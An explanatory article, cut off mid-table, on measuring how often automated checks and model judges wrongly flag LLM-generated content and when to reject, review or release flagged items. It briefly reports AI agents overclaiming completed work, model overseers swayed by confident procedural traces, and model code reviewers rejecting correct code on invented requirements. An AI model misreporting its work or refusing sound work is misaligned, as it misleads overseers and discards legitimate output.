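# Sending automated quality warnings on LLM-generated content to human review instead of rejecting automatically

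## What a quality warning is and what can be done with it

Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, now write exam questions, software, product descriptions and training data for other models. The people who run such a production line, or pipeline, can seldom read all of its output, so they use automated checks. A check is a script or a second model that inspects one item at a time. The model that wrote the item is called the generator. When a check finds something that looks wrong, it raises a quality warning, or flag, which is a report that the item may have a defect and can itself be mistaken. Someone still has to decide what to do with the flagged item. The usual options are to discard it, have a model rewrite it, correct it, show it to a person, or let it through.

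A defect is a fault that makes an item unfit for its use by some stated standard, so whether an item is defective depends on both the use and the standard. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of automated checks on test questions, gives the example of a question that depends on a diagram in a lecture video. The question works for a student who is watching the video but fails on a printed test.

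### One question, from draft to release

*Self-hosted Lecture-to-Quiz* (Shintani, 2026) describes a simple pipeline that turns lecture notes into multiple-choice questions, using a fairly small model that needs no outside service. A program extracts the text of the notes, splits it into chunks and draws up a short plan of topics. The generator then writes one question per call, with the question text (the stem), five options (A to E), the letter of the correct option (the answer key) and a brief explanation. The four wrong options are called distractors.

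One of the drafts is a question about the entropy (average uncertainty), in bits, of a source whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The answer key is 0.881 bits, which is correct because −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.8813.

The draft must first pass a set of tests. It must be valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with every required field present, exactly five options, and one marked key. It must not be a near copy of an earlier question from the same run, and no distractor may have the same numerical value as the key. If a draft fails any of these tests, the generator tries again, up to three times. The entropy question passed them all but then set off a warning, because the key is a rounded decimal and the stem gives no rounding instructions. The pipeline accepted the question anyway and wrote the warning to a log for a person to read.

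The teacher then decides what to do with the question. Shintani suggests either adding a rounding rule, such as "Round to three decimal places", or asking for the formula instead of the number. A teacher might also leave the question unchanged if no other option is close to 0.88. The last step is release, in which the questions are exported to a file that quiz software can import. No language model is involved from that point on. Shintani exported 24 questions, all from runs without warnings, so the entropy question was not among them.

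Over 15 runs, the generator needed 122 attempts to get 120 questions past the compulsory tests. Eight of the 120 carried a warning, seven about rounding and one about two distractors, log₂ 0.25 and 2 log₂ 0.5, that both equal −2. One of the rounding warnings was a false alarm. The script had reacted to the number in "≥ 0" in a thermodynamics question that involved no rounding.

### Checks that prove a fault and checks that give an opinion

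A hard check proves a fault. If a parser cannot read the JSON, a required key is missing, or a piece of code fails a test that its specification requires, the item cannot be used as it stands. A soft check reports a sign, such as a decimal without a rounding rule or a claim that another model finds unsupported, that often accompanies a defect but can also appear without one.

Programmers know this distinction from compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. Red Hat's *warnings and errors*, a chapter from an older manual for the GNU compiler GCC, defines an error as a problem that makes compilation impossible. A warning reports an unusual condition that may indicate a problem, but compilation continues. The current manual page, GCC's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings*, describes the code that triggers a warning as "not inherently erroneous" but risky. Programmers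 can add the option `-Werror`, which turns every warning into an error and so stops the build, or `-Werror=switch`, which does so for only one type of warning. These options make the compiler reject code automatically, but they don't make its warnings any more likely to be right.

A scripted check can return the same result every time and still be a guess, as Shintani's rounding check does. Moore and Diana give more examples. A script can easily find absolute terms, but these may be correct in a mathematical statement. An underscore in a code sample can look like the gap in a fill-in-the-blank question. A second defensible answer is a defect in a question with a single best answer, but not in one where students may select several. A yes-or-no check that doesn't account for the item's format can therefore flag a legitimate design choice as a defect. Some of Shintani's compulsory tests also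 involve guesses. The test for near copies rejects at a text similarity of 0.92, and the test for equal formulas tries five random values, so it would treat two different formulas as equal if their results matched at those values.

Many soft checks now use a language model, called a judge, to check whether the source supports the key, whether a second option could be right, and whether the wording is ambiguous. The prompt contains the item, perhaps with its source. In *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), two models graded every draft question on six criteria as pass, fail or uncertain, with a short reason for each grade, and a person made every decision about which questions to keep.

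A "fail" from a judge model is evidence about the item, but it also partly reflects factors unrelated to the item, including chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judge models identical input ten times with the randomness setting at zero, and some verdicts still changed. The rate ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10% across the judges. These figures may not carry over to a given pipeline, because most of the judges were picking the better of two answers rather than finding a fault in one, and all four ran on a single cloud platform. Verdicts were steadier on a different task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had one judge classify 774 runs in which an AI agent had not covered all its files, according to whether the agent admitted it. The verdicts were the same across all eight repeats for 705 runs (91.1%).

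The wording of the request also affects a judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how much 25 judges agreed with themselves when a request was reworded and when it was repeated exactly. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The drop was largest, at 0.181, when the judge had to give a grade on an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. This suggests that a plain yes-or-no request is a safer basis for a check, though four tasks is a small sample.

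Even a perfectly repeatable verdict can be wrong, since a judge that misreads a formula can misread it eight times out of eight. A judge may also miss the kinds of error that the generator makes. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit that generates exam questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, uses a judge from the same model family as its generator. It therefore treats a pass as a sign that the question is consistent with the stored source text, not as evidence that it is clinically correct.

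### Counting right and wrong warnings

Comparing a check's warnings with an expert's decisions, and counting how often they agree, can show how strong the warnings are as evidence. Suppose an LLM writes 100 questions, the check flags some of them, and an expert judges all 100 against a fixed standard. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
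|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 items are defective, and automated checks give warnings on 15 items, 6 of which are defective. The defect rate is the share of all items that are defective before any checking, here 10%. A false alarm is a warning on an item that has no defect, and this example has 9. A miss is a defective item that gets no warning, and this example has 4. Precision is the share of warnings that point to a real defect, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Recall is the share of defective items that get a warning, here 6 of 10, or 60%.

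Before the check, a question had a 10% chance of being defective. After it, the chance is 40% for a flagged question and just under 5% (4 of 85) for an unflagged one. A flagged question is therefore four times as likely to be defective as it was before the check, but it is still more likely to be sound than defective.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for teams that build products on language models, uses "true positive rate" as another name for recall and pairs it with the true negative rate, the share of good outputs that a check correctly passes. In the table that is 81 of 90, or 90%. It may seem odd that a check can treat 90% of sound items correctly while most of its warnings are false. The reason is that sound items outnumber defective ones nine to one, so a small slice of the large group outweighs most of the small one. Take the same check to a worse generator, with 30 defective questions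 in 100, and it will flag 18 of those and 7 of the 70 sound ones. Precision rises to 72% although nothing about the check has changed. It follows that when a team switches to a better generator, the warnings from its old checks become less trustworthy.

Accuracy, the share of items on which the check and the expert agree, does not show any of this. The check in the table is right on 87 of 100 items, but a check that never raised a warning would be right on 90 and find no problems. Moore and Diana declined for a similar reason to treat overall accuracy as recall in the studies they reviewed. Real checks vary widely on these measures, and the only way to find out how a check performs in a given pipeline is to compare its warnings with human decisions on that pipeline's own items.

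### What can happen to a flagged item

A handling rule determines what the pipeline does with a given kind of warning. Six are in common use, and the effect of each depends on whether the warning is a false alarm or points to a real defect.

| Handling rule | If the flagged item is sound | If it is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The pipeline loses a good item | The defect goes no further |
| Regenerate | A new draft replaces a good one and may be worse | The new draft may be free of the defect, repeat it or bring another |
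| Edit | The item changes for no reason, perhaps for the worse | The edit may remove the defect, miss it or add one |
| Hold for a person | The item waits; the reviewer releases it, or drops it by mistake | The item waits; the reviewer stops or repairs it, or lets it pass by mistake |
| Release with a label | Users get a good item under undeserved suspicion | Users get the defect along with notice of it |
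| Log only | The item goes out as it is | The defect goes out, and a record remains for later |

*MS-Exam-Gen* rejects a question if the judge reports any major issue, and the developers keep the verdict and the reason on file.

Regeneration and editing are both forms of repair. In *ORQA*, a set of questions about occupational knowledge, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) send a failed question to a regeneration step designed for that failure, and the new version re-enters the sequence of checks at the one the old version failed. They instead reject questions that three small models can all answer without the source, because those are too easy. Regeneration can cover the whole item or a single component, such as one distractor. An edit that changes only the words at fault is narrower still. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 questions, one model searches the web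 for evidence against the explanation of a flagged question, a second revises the stem or supplies a missing premise, and a human reviewer confirms each change. About a third of the questions went through at least one such round. Any repair can also introduce errors, and its damage rate is the share of correct content that it makes wrong.

Holding an item for a person means putting it in a review queue, the list of flagged items awaiting a human decision. Not every warning has to go into the queue. *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, has a group of models vote repeatedly on whether to keep each answer option. In its example with nine votes, an option with fewer than five votes in favour is dropped automatically, one with six or more is kept, and only an option with exactly five goes to a reviewer, who looks at the evidence and approves or discards it.

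Labels are useful for cases that no one available can decide. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a human-written benchmark. They could not settle 689 of them and published these as a separate set, labeling each question with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

Logging is common in live products, where users get an answer within seconds. hamel.dev distinguishes guardrails from evaluators. Guardrails are quick checks that run before the user sees anything and can trigger a redaction, a refusal or a new attempt. Evaluators mostly run afterwards, and their results go into dashboards and later tests without blocking anything.

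Rejecting all 15 flagged questions in the table of 100 would remove 6 defective questions and 9 sound ones. A reviewer who made no mistakes would remove only the 6 defective ones. Logging the warnings would release all 15. The 4 defective questions that the check missed are released under all three rules, because the rules apply only to flagged questions. A pipeline can use different rules for different checks. Shintani's retries after a failed compulsory test and logs a missing rounding instruction, much as a programmer can make one type of compiler warning fatal and leave the rest as they are.

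## Measuring how often warnings are wrong

A team usually has to estimate precision and recall from samples. Labeling a random sample of flagged items gives an estimate of precision. Estimating recall also requires a random sample of unflagged items, because those include the problems the check missed.

### Labeling two samples

Before drawing the two samples, the team writes down what counts as a defect and stores every generated item, including any that the pipeline would normally discard. The samples are then shuffled together, and an expert labels them without knowing which items have warnings, because someone who knows about a warning may look harder for a fault. If there are only a few hundred warnings, as in a later example with 266 on 1,100 benchmark questions, the team can have every item with a warning labeled and sample only the rest.

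Suppose a generator has written 10,000 questions and a check has flagged 1,500. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the output | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Questions labeled | 200 | 200 |
| Defective among those labeled | 80 | 8 |
| Share defective | 40% | 4% |
| Estimated defective questions in the output | 600 | 340 |

Precision, measured directly from the flagged sample, is 40%. For recall, each label is weighted by the number of questions it represents, which is 7.5 for a flagged question and 42.5 for an unflagged one. This gives 600 defective questions with a warning and 340 without, so recall is 600 of 940, or 64%, and the defect rate is 9.4%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 91%, because 80 of the 88 defective questions in the two samples were flagged.

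Both estimates need an interval. For 80 of 200, the usual formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a 95% interval of 33% to 47%. That formula is unreliable for counts as small as 8 of 200, but the exact Clopper–Pearson method gives 1.7% to 7.7%. Across 8,500 unflagged questions, that is about 150 to 660 missed defects. Recall could therefore be as low as 48% or as high as 80%, even if the estimate for the flagged questions were exact. Estimating recall takes far more labels than estimating precision. Labeling 400 unflagged questions and finding 16 defects would narrow the recall range only to between 52% and 75%.

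If the expert finds no defects in a sample of n unflagged items, the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is roughly 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. It works because, if the true share of defects is p, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no defects in 20 questions, the bound is about 15%. With none in 200, it is about 1.5%, which would still mean nearly 130 missed defects in the 8,500.

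### How precision depends on the defect rate

Because precision changes with the defect rate, as in the earlier example of a worse generator, a team that wants to predict it for a new batch needs the recall R and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound items that get a warning. Let q be the defect rate. Out of N items, qN are defective, and the check flags qRN of these. The other (1 − q)N are sound, and it flags (1 − q)FN of these. Dividing the correct warnings by all the warnings cancels N:

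precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)F)

The precision of a check with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate depends on the defect rate. In 1,000 items with a 5% defect rate, the check flags 45 of the 50 defective items and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 45 of its 140 warnings are correct, a precision of 32%. At a 30% defect rate, it flags 270 of the 300 defective items and 70 of the 700 sound ones, so precision rises to 79%.

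When defects are rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision much more than recall does. At the 5% defect rate, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to 49%. Most warnings are right only if q/(1 − q) is greater than F/R, where q is the defect rate, F is the false-alarm rate and R is recall. For this check, the defect rate would have to be above 10%.

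The formula assumes that R and F stay the same from one batch to the next, which is doubtful if a new generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Published figures are also easy to misread, because "false-positive rate" can mean either F or the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus precision. For the check above, at a 5% defect rate, F is 10% but 68% of warnings are false.

### Sensitivity and criterion

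A check can raise more false alarms because it has become worse at telling good items from bad, or because it now warns on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for studying perception, separates the two. It treats every item as producing some amount of suspicion. Defective items produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the check warns whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. If z(x) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it, then

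d′ = z(R) − z(F) and c = −½[z(R) + z(F)].

A criterion of zero lies halfway between the groups, and a negative criterion means the check is biased towards warning. The check with R = 90% and F = 10% has a d′ of 2.56 and a criterion of zero. In the next table, d′ stays the same and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 5% defects | Precision at 30% defects |
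|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (few warnings) | 69% | 2% | 65% | 94% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| Low (many warnings) | 98% | 31% | 14% | 58% |

The check is equally able to tell good content from bad in all three rows. If the problem is the threshold, a team can adjust it, but low sensitivity calls for a better model or better evidence.

A model judge's threshold can shift for reasons unrelated to the item it is judging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one, in which case a customer review supplied as evidence reveals the breach. Five models acted as overseers, accepting or rejecting each recommendation.

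The researchers presented the recommendation either alone or with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant claims to have taken. The shortest trace was a four-step summary. A longer one went through every requirement, and the longest added a claim that the assistant had double-checked one requirement. In the flawed recommendations, that was the requirement they broke. The researchers also varied whether each review included its restaurant's name. Three runs of every combination gave 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

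Overseers still caught 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations when the trace gave a confident account of careful checking, but they raised more false alarms. When the reviews had no restaurant names, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. Sensitivity hardly changed (2.42 and 2.66), while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning that overseers flagged recommendations more readily. The fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% reflects this shift rather than a loss of ability.

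The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest one, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer reported that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant names eliminated this problem and cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate with the longest trace from 96% to 65%. Filtering by stated confidence would not have helped, because Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

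Chen and colleagues also compare errors with and without the detailed trace for a hypothetical 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Without a trace, the overseers miss 7 of the 500 flawed ones (1.4%) and reject 195 of the 500 correct ones (39%), for a total of 202 errors. With a detailed trace, they miss none but reject 300 correct ones. The trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it reduces total harm only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

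The even split between flawed and correct work favors the trace. With the same miss and false-alarm rates but only 5% of items defective, the trace would prevent 0.7 misses per 1,000 items and add about 200 false alarms, and the break-even ratio would be 285. The near-perfect detection is also specific to this test, since the evidence against every flawed recommendation was easy to see. Detection might differ for better-hidden faults.

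### Models as reviewers of code

Models that review code make the same kind of one-sided errors. Here, a warning means the model rejected the code, and running tests can often show whether the rejection was correct.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program. The effect of the prompt was most extreme for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the first prompt, 58.5% under the second and 73.2% under the third, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Jin and Chen also sorted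 the reasons that the five models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. Nearly half were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example that would prove the fault, and 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain.

False-alarm rates can differ widely between models. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog. Each pair has a correct and a faulty design for the same specification. Simulation confirmed the labels, and 97 of the faulty designs are real failures by code-writing models. The reviewing models saw one design at a time. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faults 59 times. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faults, so their recall barely differed, but false-alarm rates ran from 2% to 59%.

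Half the designs in this test are faulty, which is far more than most pipelines produce. At a more ordinary defect rate of, say, 10%, the precision formula gives about 86% for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has a recall of 96.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. GPT-4.1 has a slightly higher recall of 98.2%, but its false-alarm rate of 58.8% would lower its precision to about 16%. Haiku's precision is uncertain because its false-alarm rate is based on 2 wrong rejections in 114. The exact interval for that rate reaches 6.2%, at which precision would be 63%.

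Teams often estimate recall by planting errors in good items, since they then know where the defects are, but this can make recall look better than it is. On 42 of Mahmud's designs for which both kinds of fault were available, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud also had three models answer five times each per design. They gave five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of the designs, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy. Requiring reviewers to trace the circuit's behavior in writing before giving the verdict raised the accuracy of three of the weaker ones by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false alarms.

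Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models. Under the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct when given the longest prompt, compared with an average of 60.7% for the original five models. Many of the remaining "false alarms" were programs that had been wrongly labeled correct.

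In one of the three sets of programs, the published tests never ran because the code defined them without calling them. That set's 533 pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Farrag checked the programs against stronger tests, dropped those whose labels failed and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. On these audited labels, the false-alarm rate was 10.6% for a plain verdict and 16.0% for the longest prompt. Farrag then looked for valid inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs, concentrating on programs the reviewers had rejected. In all, 79 programs that had passed the audit proved defective. With the labels corrected, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

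The next table gives the share of rejections that would fall on correct code under the longest prompt.

| Labels | False-alarm rate | Wrong rejections at 10% defects | Wrong rejections at 30% defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 16.0% | 59.2% | 27.3% |
| Corrected | 5.9% | 34.7% | 12.1% |

Even on the corrected labels, a pipeline with a 10% defect rate that acted on every rejection would be wrong in about a third of those cases. The corrected rates may also be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on rejected programs, and some accepted programs that still count as sound may have undiscovered defects. With the longest prompt, reviewers raise more false alarms but also propose corrections that a developer can work with. When they rightly rejected a buggy program, their proposed correction passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time.

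### When the label is wrong

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found a similar problem in a test of fact-checking. They altered one fact in the source passages that accompanied questions, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged every answer against the originals. An automatic label recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted falsehood. A judge's flag on an answer that had not adopted it counted as a false alarm.

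In one of the researchers' examples, an answer about US accounting rules avoided the planted error but attributed a change in lease accounting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source named a different body. The judge had been asked to flag any factual error, and it correctly flagged this one. The warning still counted as a false alarm because the label covered only the planted error.

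A person reviewed 25 such apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained some other real error, in 2 the label was mistaken, and 1 was unclear. By the rule of three, zero in 25 gives an upper bound of about 12% on the share of apparent false alarms that are genuine. If the unclear case were a false alarm, the bound would be about 18%. Neither number is an estimate for all the flags in the experiment, because the reviewer worked through a list built to cover different kinds of answers rather than a random sample. The review does show that the judges' measured precision, between 78% and 94% depending on the pairing of models, understates their true precision.

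Bad labels can produce false misses too. Mahmud removed six of its original 120 pairs of circuits because the "faulty" design in each had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses.

Someone should therefore read the check's stated reason, and test it where possible, before counting a warning as a false alarm. But re-examining only the items on which the check and the label disagree tends to favor the check, because it misses the errors they share. Reviewers should also re-examine a random sample of the items on which they agree. Selvam and Ghosh did this for 31 answers that had neither adopted the planted claim nor been flagged, and found no overlooked errors.

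### Agreement between people and model judges

Many defects have no definitive test, so the label is one person's opinion. In *MeditronFO*, by Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), a clinician audited 60 items from an early version of a medical question-and-answer training set and rejected 10. Two model judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, graded the same items.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
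|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 10 items the clinician rejected | 9 | 8 |
| Passed, of the 50 items the clinician accepted | 33 | 39 |
| Precision | 35% (9 of 26) | 42% (8 of 19) |

Both judges would work reasonably well as a filter before human review, but automatic rejection would discard more good items than bad ones. The sample is small, so the exact confidence interval for 9 of 10 is wide, from about 55% to nearly 100%.

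Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It equals (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini and the clinician made the same decision on 42 of the 60 items, or 70%. Given how often each of them rejected, chance would produce 54%. Kappa is therefore about 0.34, roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

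Agreement was often worse on what was wrong with an item. For the four types of fault that the clinician marked, kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.52. The highest value was for Gemini on ambiguous questions, where Gemini found 5 of the 10 that the clinician marked. Each judge found 3 of 6 factual errors and only 1 of 4 hallucinations (invented content). A judge can therefore flag the right item for the wrong reason, which matters if the item is then repaired based on that reason.

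With a single clinician, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models' errors. In another part of the same project, clinicians compared pairs of answers to medical cases. When they judged which answer was safer, their kappa with one another was only 0.306, and a model judge's agreement with them was about the same, at 0.311. If two experts agree that little, the written standard needs to be improved before anyone uses it to measure a check's accuracy.

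### Separate rates for separate kinds of warning

One overall figure can hide a check whose warnings are mostly wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They ran all twelve on 15 recent astrophysics papers and all but one on 15 recent machine learning papers. To measure recall, they planted 357 errors in copies of the papers. To measure false alarms, they used copies without planted errors and checked whether each criticism was clearly false, since a published paper can contain genuine errors.

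For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were false, but the rate depended heavily on the subject of the flag. Across the stronger systems, 3% of the flags about general issues, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results, were false. For flags about mathematics, the rate was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and these false flags made up half of all false alarms in both fields.

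The labels also have weaknesses. Models and scripts did the checking, and they used different methods for different subjects. A panel of three models judged the general flags, while a computer-algebra tool checked the mathematics flags. That tool is part of Skepthical, which is the researchers' own system and one of the twelve. The difference in methods may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large in both fields, so a team would have good reason to treat the two kinds of warning differently.

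The mix of warnings can also distort comparisons over time. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a longer, more detailed prompt, its false alarms on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, mainly because it raised fewer of the reliable general ones. The share of flags that were false therefore rose from 9% to 13%, even though the papers' writers would have had fewer false criticisms to deal with.

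The team therefore needs to draw a separate sample for each kind of warning. If mathematics flags are 5% of all warnings, a random sample of 200 flagged items will include only about ten of them, too few to reliably distinguish a false share of 30% from one of 67%. The team can label 50 or 100 of each kind and then weight the results by how common each kind is, as it does with the flagged and unflagged samples.

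## Choosing between automatic rejection, human review and release

Once a team knows how often a kind of warning is right, it can work out whether rejecting, reviewing or releasing the flagged items costs least. Let p be the chance that a flagged item is defective, estimated from the measured precision of that kind of warning. Let C be the cost of releasing a defective item, V the value lost by discarding a sound one, and r the cost of one review, all in the same unit, such as dollars.

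### The cost of each rule

Releasing the item costs C if it is defective and nothing if it is sound, so the average cost is pC. Rejecting it costs V if it is sound, for an average of (1 − p)V. A reviewer who never makes a mistake stops every defective item and passes every sound one, so review costs r whatever the item turns out to be. Review is therefore cheaper than release when r < pC and cheaper than rejection when r < (1 − p)V. Both conditions hold when

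r/C < p < 1 − r/V

Suppose a faulty exam question costs 100 in complaints and regrading, a sound question is worth 20, and a review costs 2. Review is then the cheapest option if the probability p that a question is faulty is between 2% and 90%.

| Chance of a defect | Release | Reject | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | Release |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 2 | Review |
| 40% | 40 | 12 | 2 | Review |
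| 95% | 95 | 1 | 2 | Reject |

Now suppose the generator can replace a question in seconds, so V is only 1. The upper limit becomes 1 − 2/1, which is negative, so review is never worthwhile because it costs 2 to rescue a question worth 1. The remaining options are release and rejection, and their costs are equal at p = V/(C + V), or about 1%. The pipeline should therefore reject almost every question that gets a warning.

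The cost of the cheaper automatic rule is highest at this same crossing point, where it equals CV/(C + V). Review can therefore be worthwhile only if its cost, r, is below that amount, which is 16.7 in the first example and 0.99 in the second. When a defect costs far more than a sound item is worth, CV/(C + V) is close to V, so the test is roughly whether a review costs less than a sound item is worth.

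In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated C and r for a content moderation system that either accepts a language model's verdict or sends the case to a person. They calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate, and the cost of an error as the revenue a business would expect to lose from customers who leave because of it. In their experiments, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by the rule above a person should see a case only when the model's probability of being wrong, p, is above 64%, compared with 2% in the exam example.

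The paper's own cost formula would send more cases to human review because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for each error the system lets through and subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches. A team that used this formula would start reviewing at 32%.

### Reviewers who miss defects

Bachar and colleagues also assume that the reviewer catches every error. Suppose instead that reviewers let through a share m of the defective items they see. Review then costs r + pmC, and it is the cheapest rule when

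r / ((1 − m)C) < p < (V − r) / (V + mC)

The next table keeps V at 20 and r at 2.

| Share of defects the reviewer misses | Review is cheapest if C = 100 | Review is cheapest if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% to 90% | 0.2% to 90% |
| 10% | 2.2% to 60% | 0.22% to 15% |
| 20% | 2.5% to 45% | 0.25% to 8.2% |
| 50% | 4% to 26% | 0.4% to 3.5% |

The lower limit hardly moves, because even a careless reviewer catches some defects that would otherwise be released. The upper limit drops quickly, because each missed defect costs C and would have been stopped by rejection. Reviewers can also discard sound items by mistake, but this matters less here. If a reviewer who misses 20% of defects also wrongly discards 10% of sound items, the range for C = 100 shrinks only from 2.5–45% to 4.9–42%.

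A team seldom needs to know p exactly. In the earlier invented sample, the interval for precision ran from 33% to 47%. If the reviewer is perfect, review is the best choice anywhere from 2% to 90%, so more labels would not change the decision. If the reviewer misses 20%, rejection becomes better above 45%, which falls inside the interval, so the sample doesn't settle the choice. But a wrong choice would do little harm, because the two rules have similar losses near that limit. At p = 47%, the loss is 11.4 for review and 10.6 for rejection.

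### Chow's rule

The cost rule is a version of an older result about machines that recognize characters and other patterns. Such a machine can output its best guess or pass the case to someone else. C. K. Chow described the best policy for choosing between the two in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), building on work from 1957. In this literature, "reject" means passing the case on, which corresponds to sending an item to review, not discarding it.

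*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) says the machine should decline whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the machine should decline when the probability of the first class lies between c and 1 − c. The cost rule gives the same limits when C = V = 1 and r = c. Charoenphakdee and colleagues require c to be below 0.5, and the quick test gives the same bound because CV/(C + V) is ½ when C = V = 1.

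Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A content pipeline usually can't, because releasing a defective item and discarding a good one harm different people in different ways. Its two limits are therefore rarely symmetrical.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) also showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. For a content pipeline, this is a reason to estimate p from labeled items and to set a separate limit for each kind of warning. The restaurant experiment showed that a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for an estimate from labeled items.

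### When to reject automatically

Automatic rejection is clearly right for proven faults. If a parser cannot read an item, p is close to 1, and a reviewer could only confirm the fault. But a fault is proven only if the test is reliable, as the mislabeled circuits in the Verilog experiment showed.

Automatic rejection also suits items that cost almost nothing to replace, as the example with V = 1 showed. If reviewers can miss defects, it suits uses in which a single bad item does great harm as well. For a perfect reviewer, the upper limit on p for review, 1 − r/V, does not depend on C, so even enormous harm would be no reason to skip review. But when C = 1,000 and reviewers miss one defect in five, rejection is better than review once p exceeds 8.2%.

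Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, chose automatic rejection knowing that close to half of their warnings were false. RARE is a method for building tests of retrieval systems, the search software that finds passages for a language model to answer from. It breaks financial reports, laws and patents into single facts and then has GPT-5 write questions that require up to four of those facts together. For each set of facts the generator writes several differently worded candidates. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, then judges every candidate on five points:

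- whether it makes sense without the original document
- whether it gives away part of the answer
- whether it needs all of the chosen facts and no others
- whether its wording is clear
- whether the facts lead to a single answer

A candidate that fails on any point is out. The pipeline ranks the survivors and keeps only the best one.

To test the filters, eight researchers judged 480 items against the same criteria the model had used. Half were single facts from an earlier filter and half were questions. In each half, the model had failed 120 items and passed 120.

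| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by the model and truly defective | 69 | 61 |
| Failed by the model but sound | 51 | 59 |
| Passed by the model but defective | 8 | 12 |
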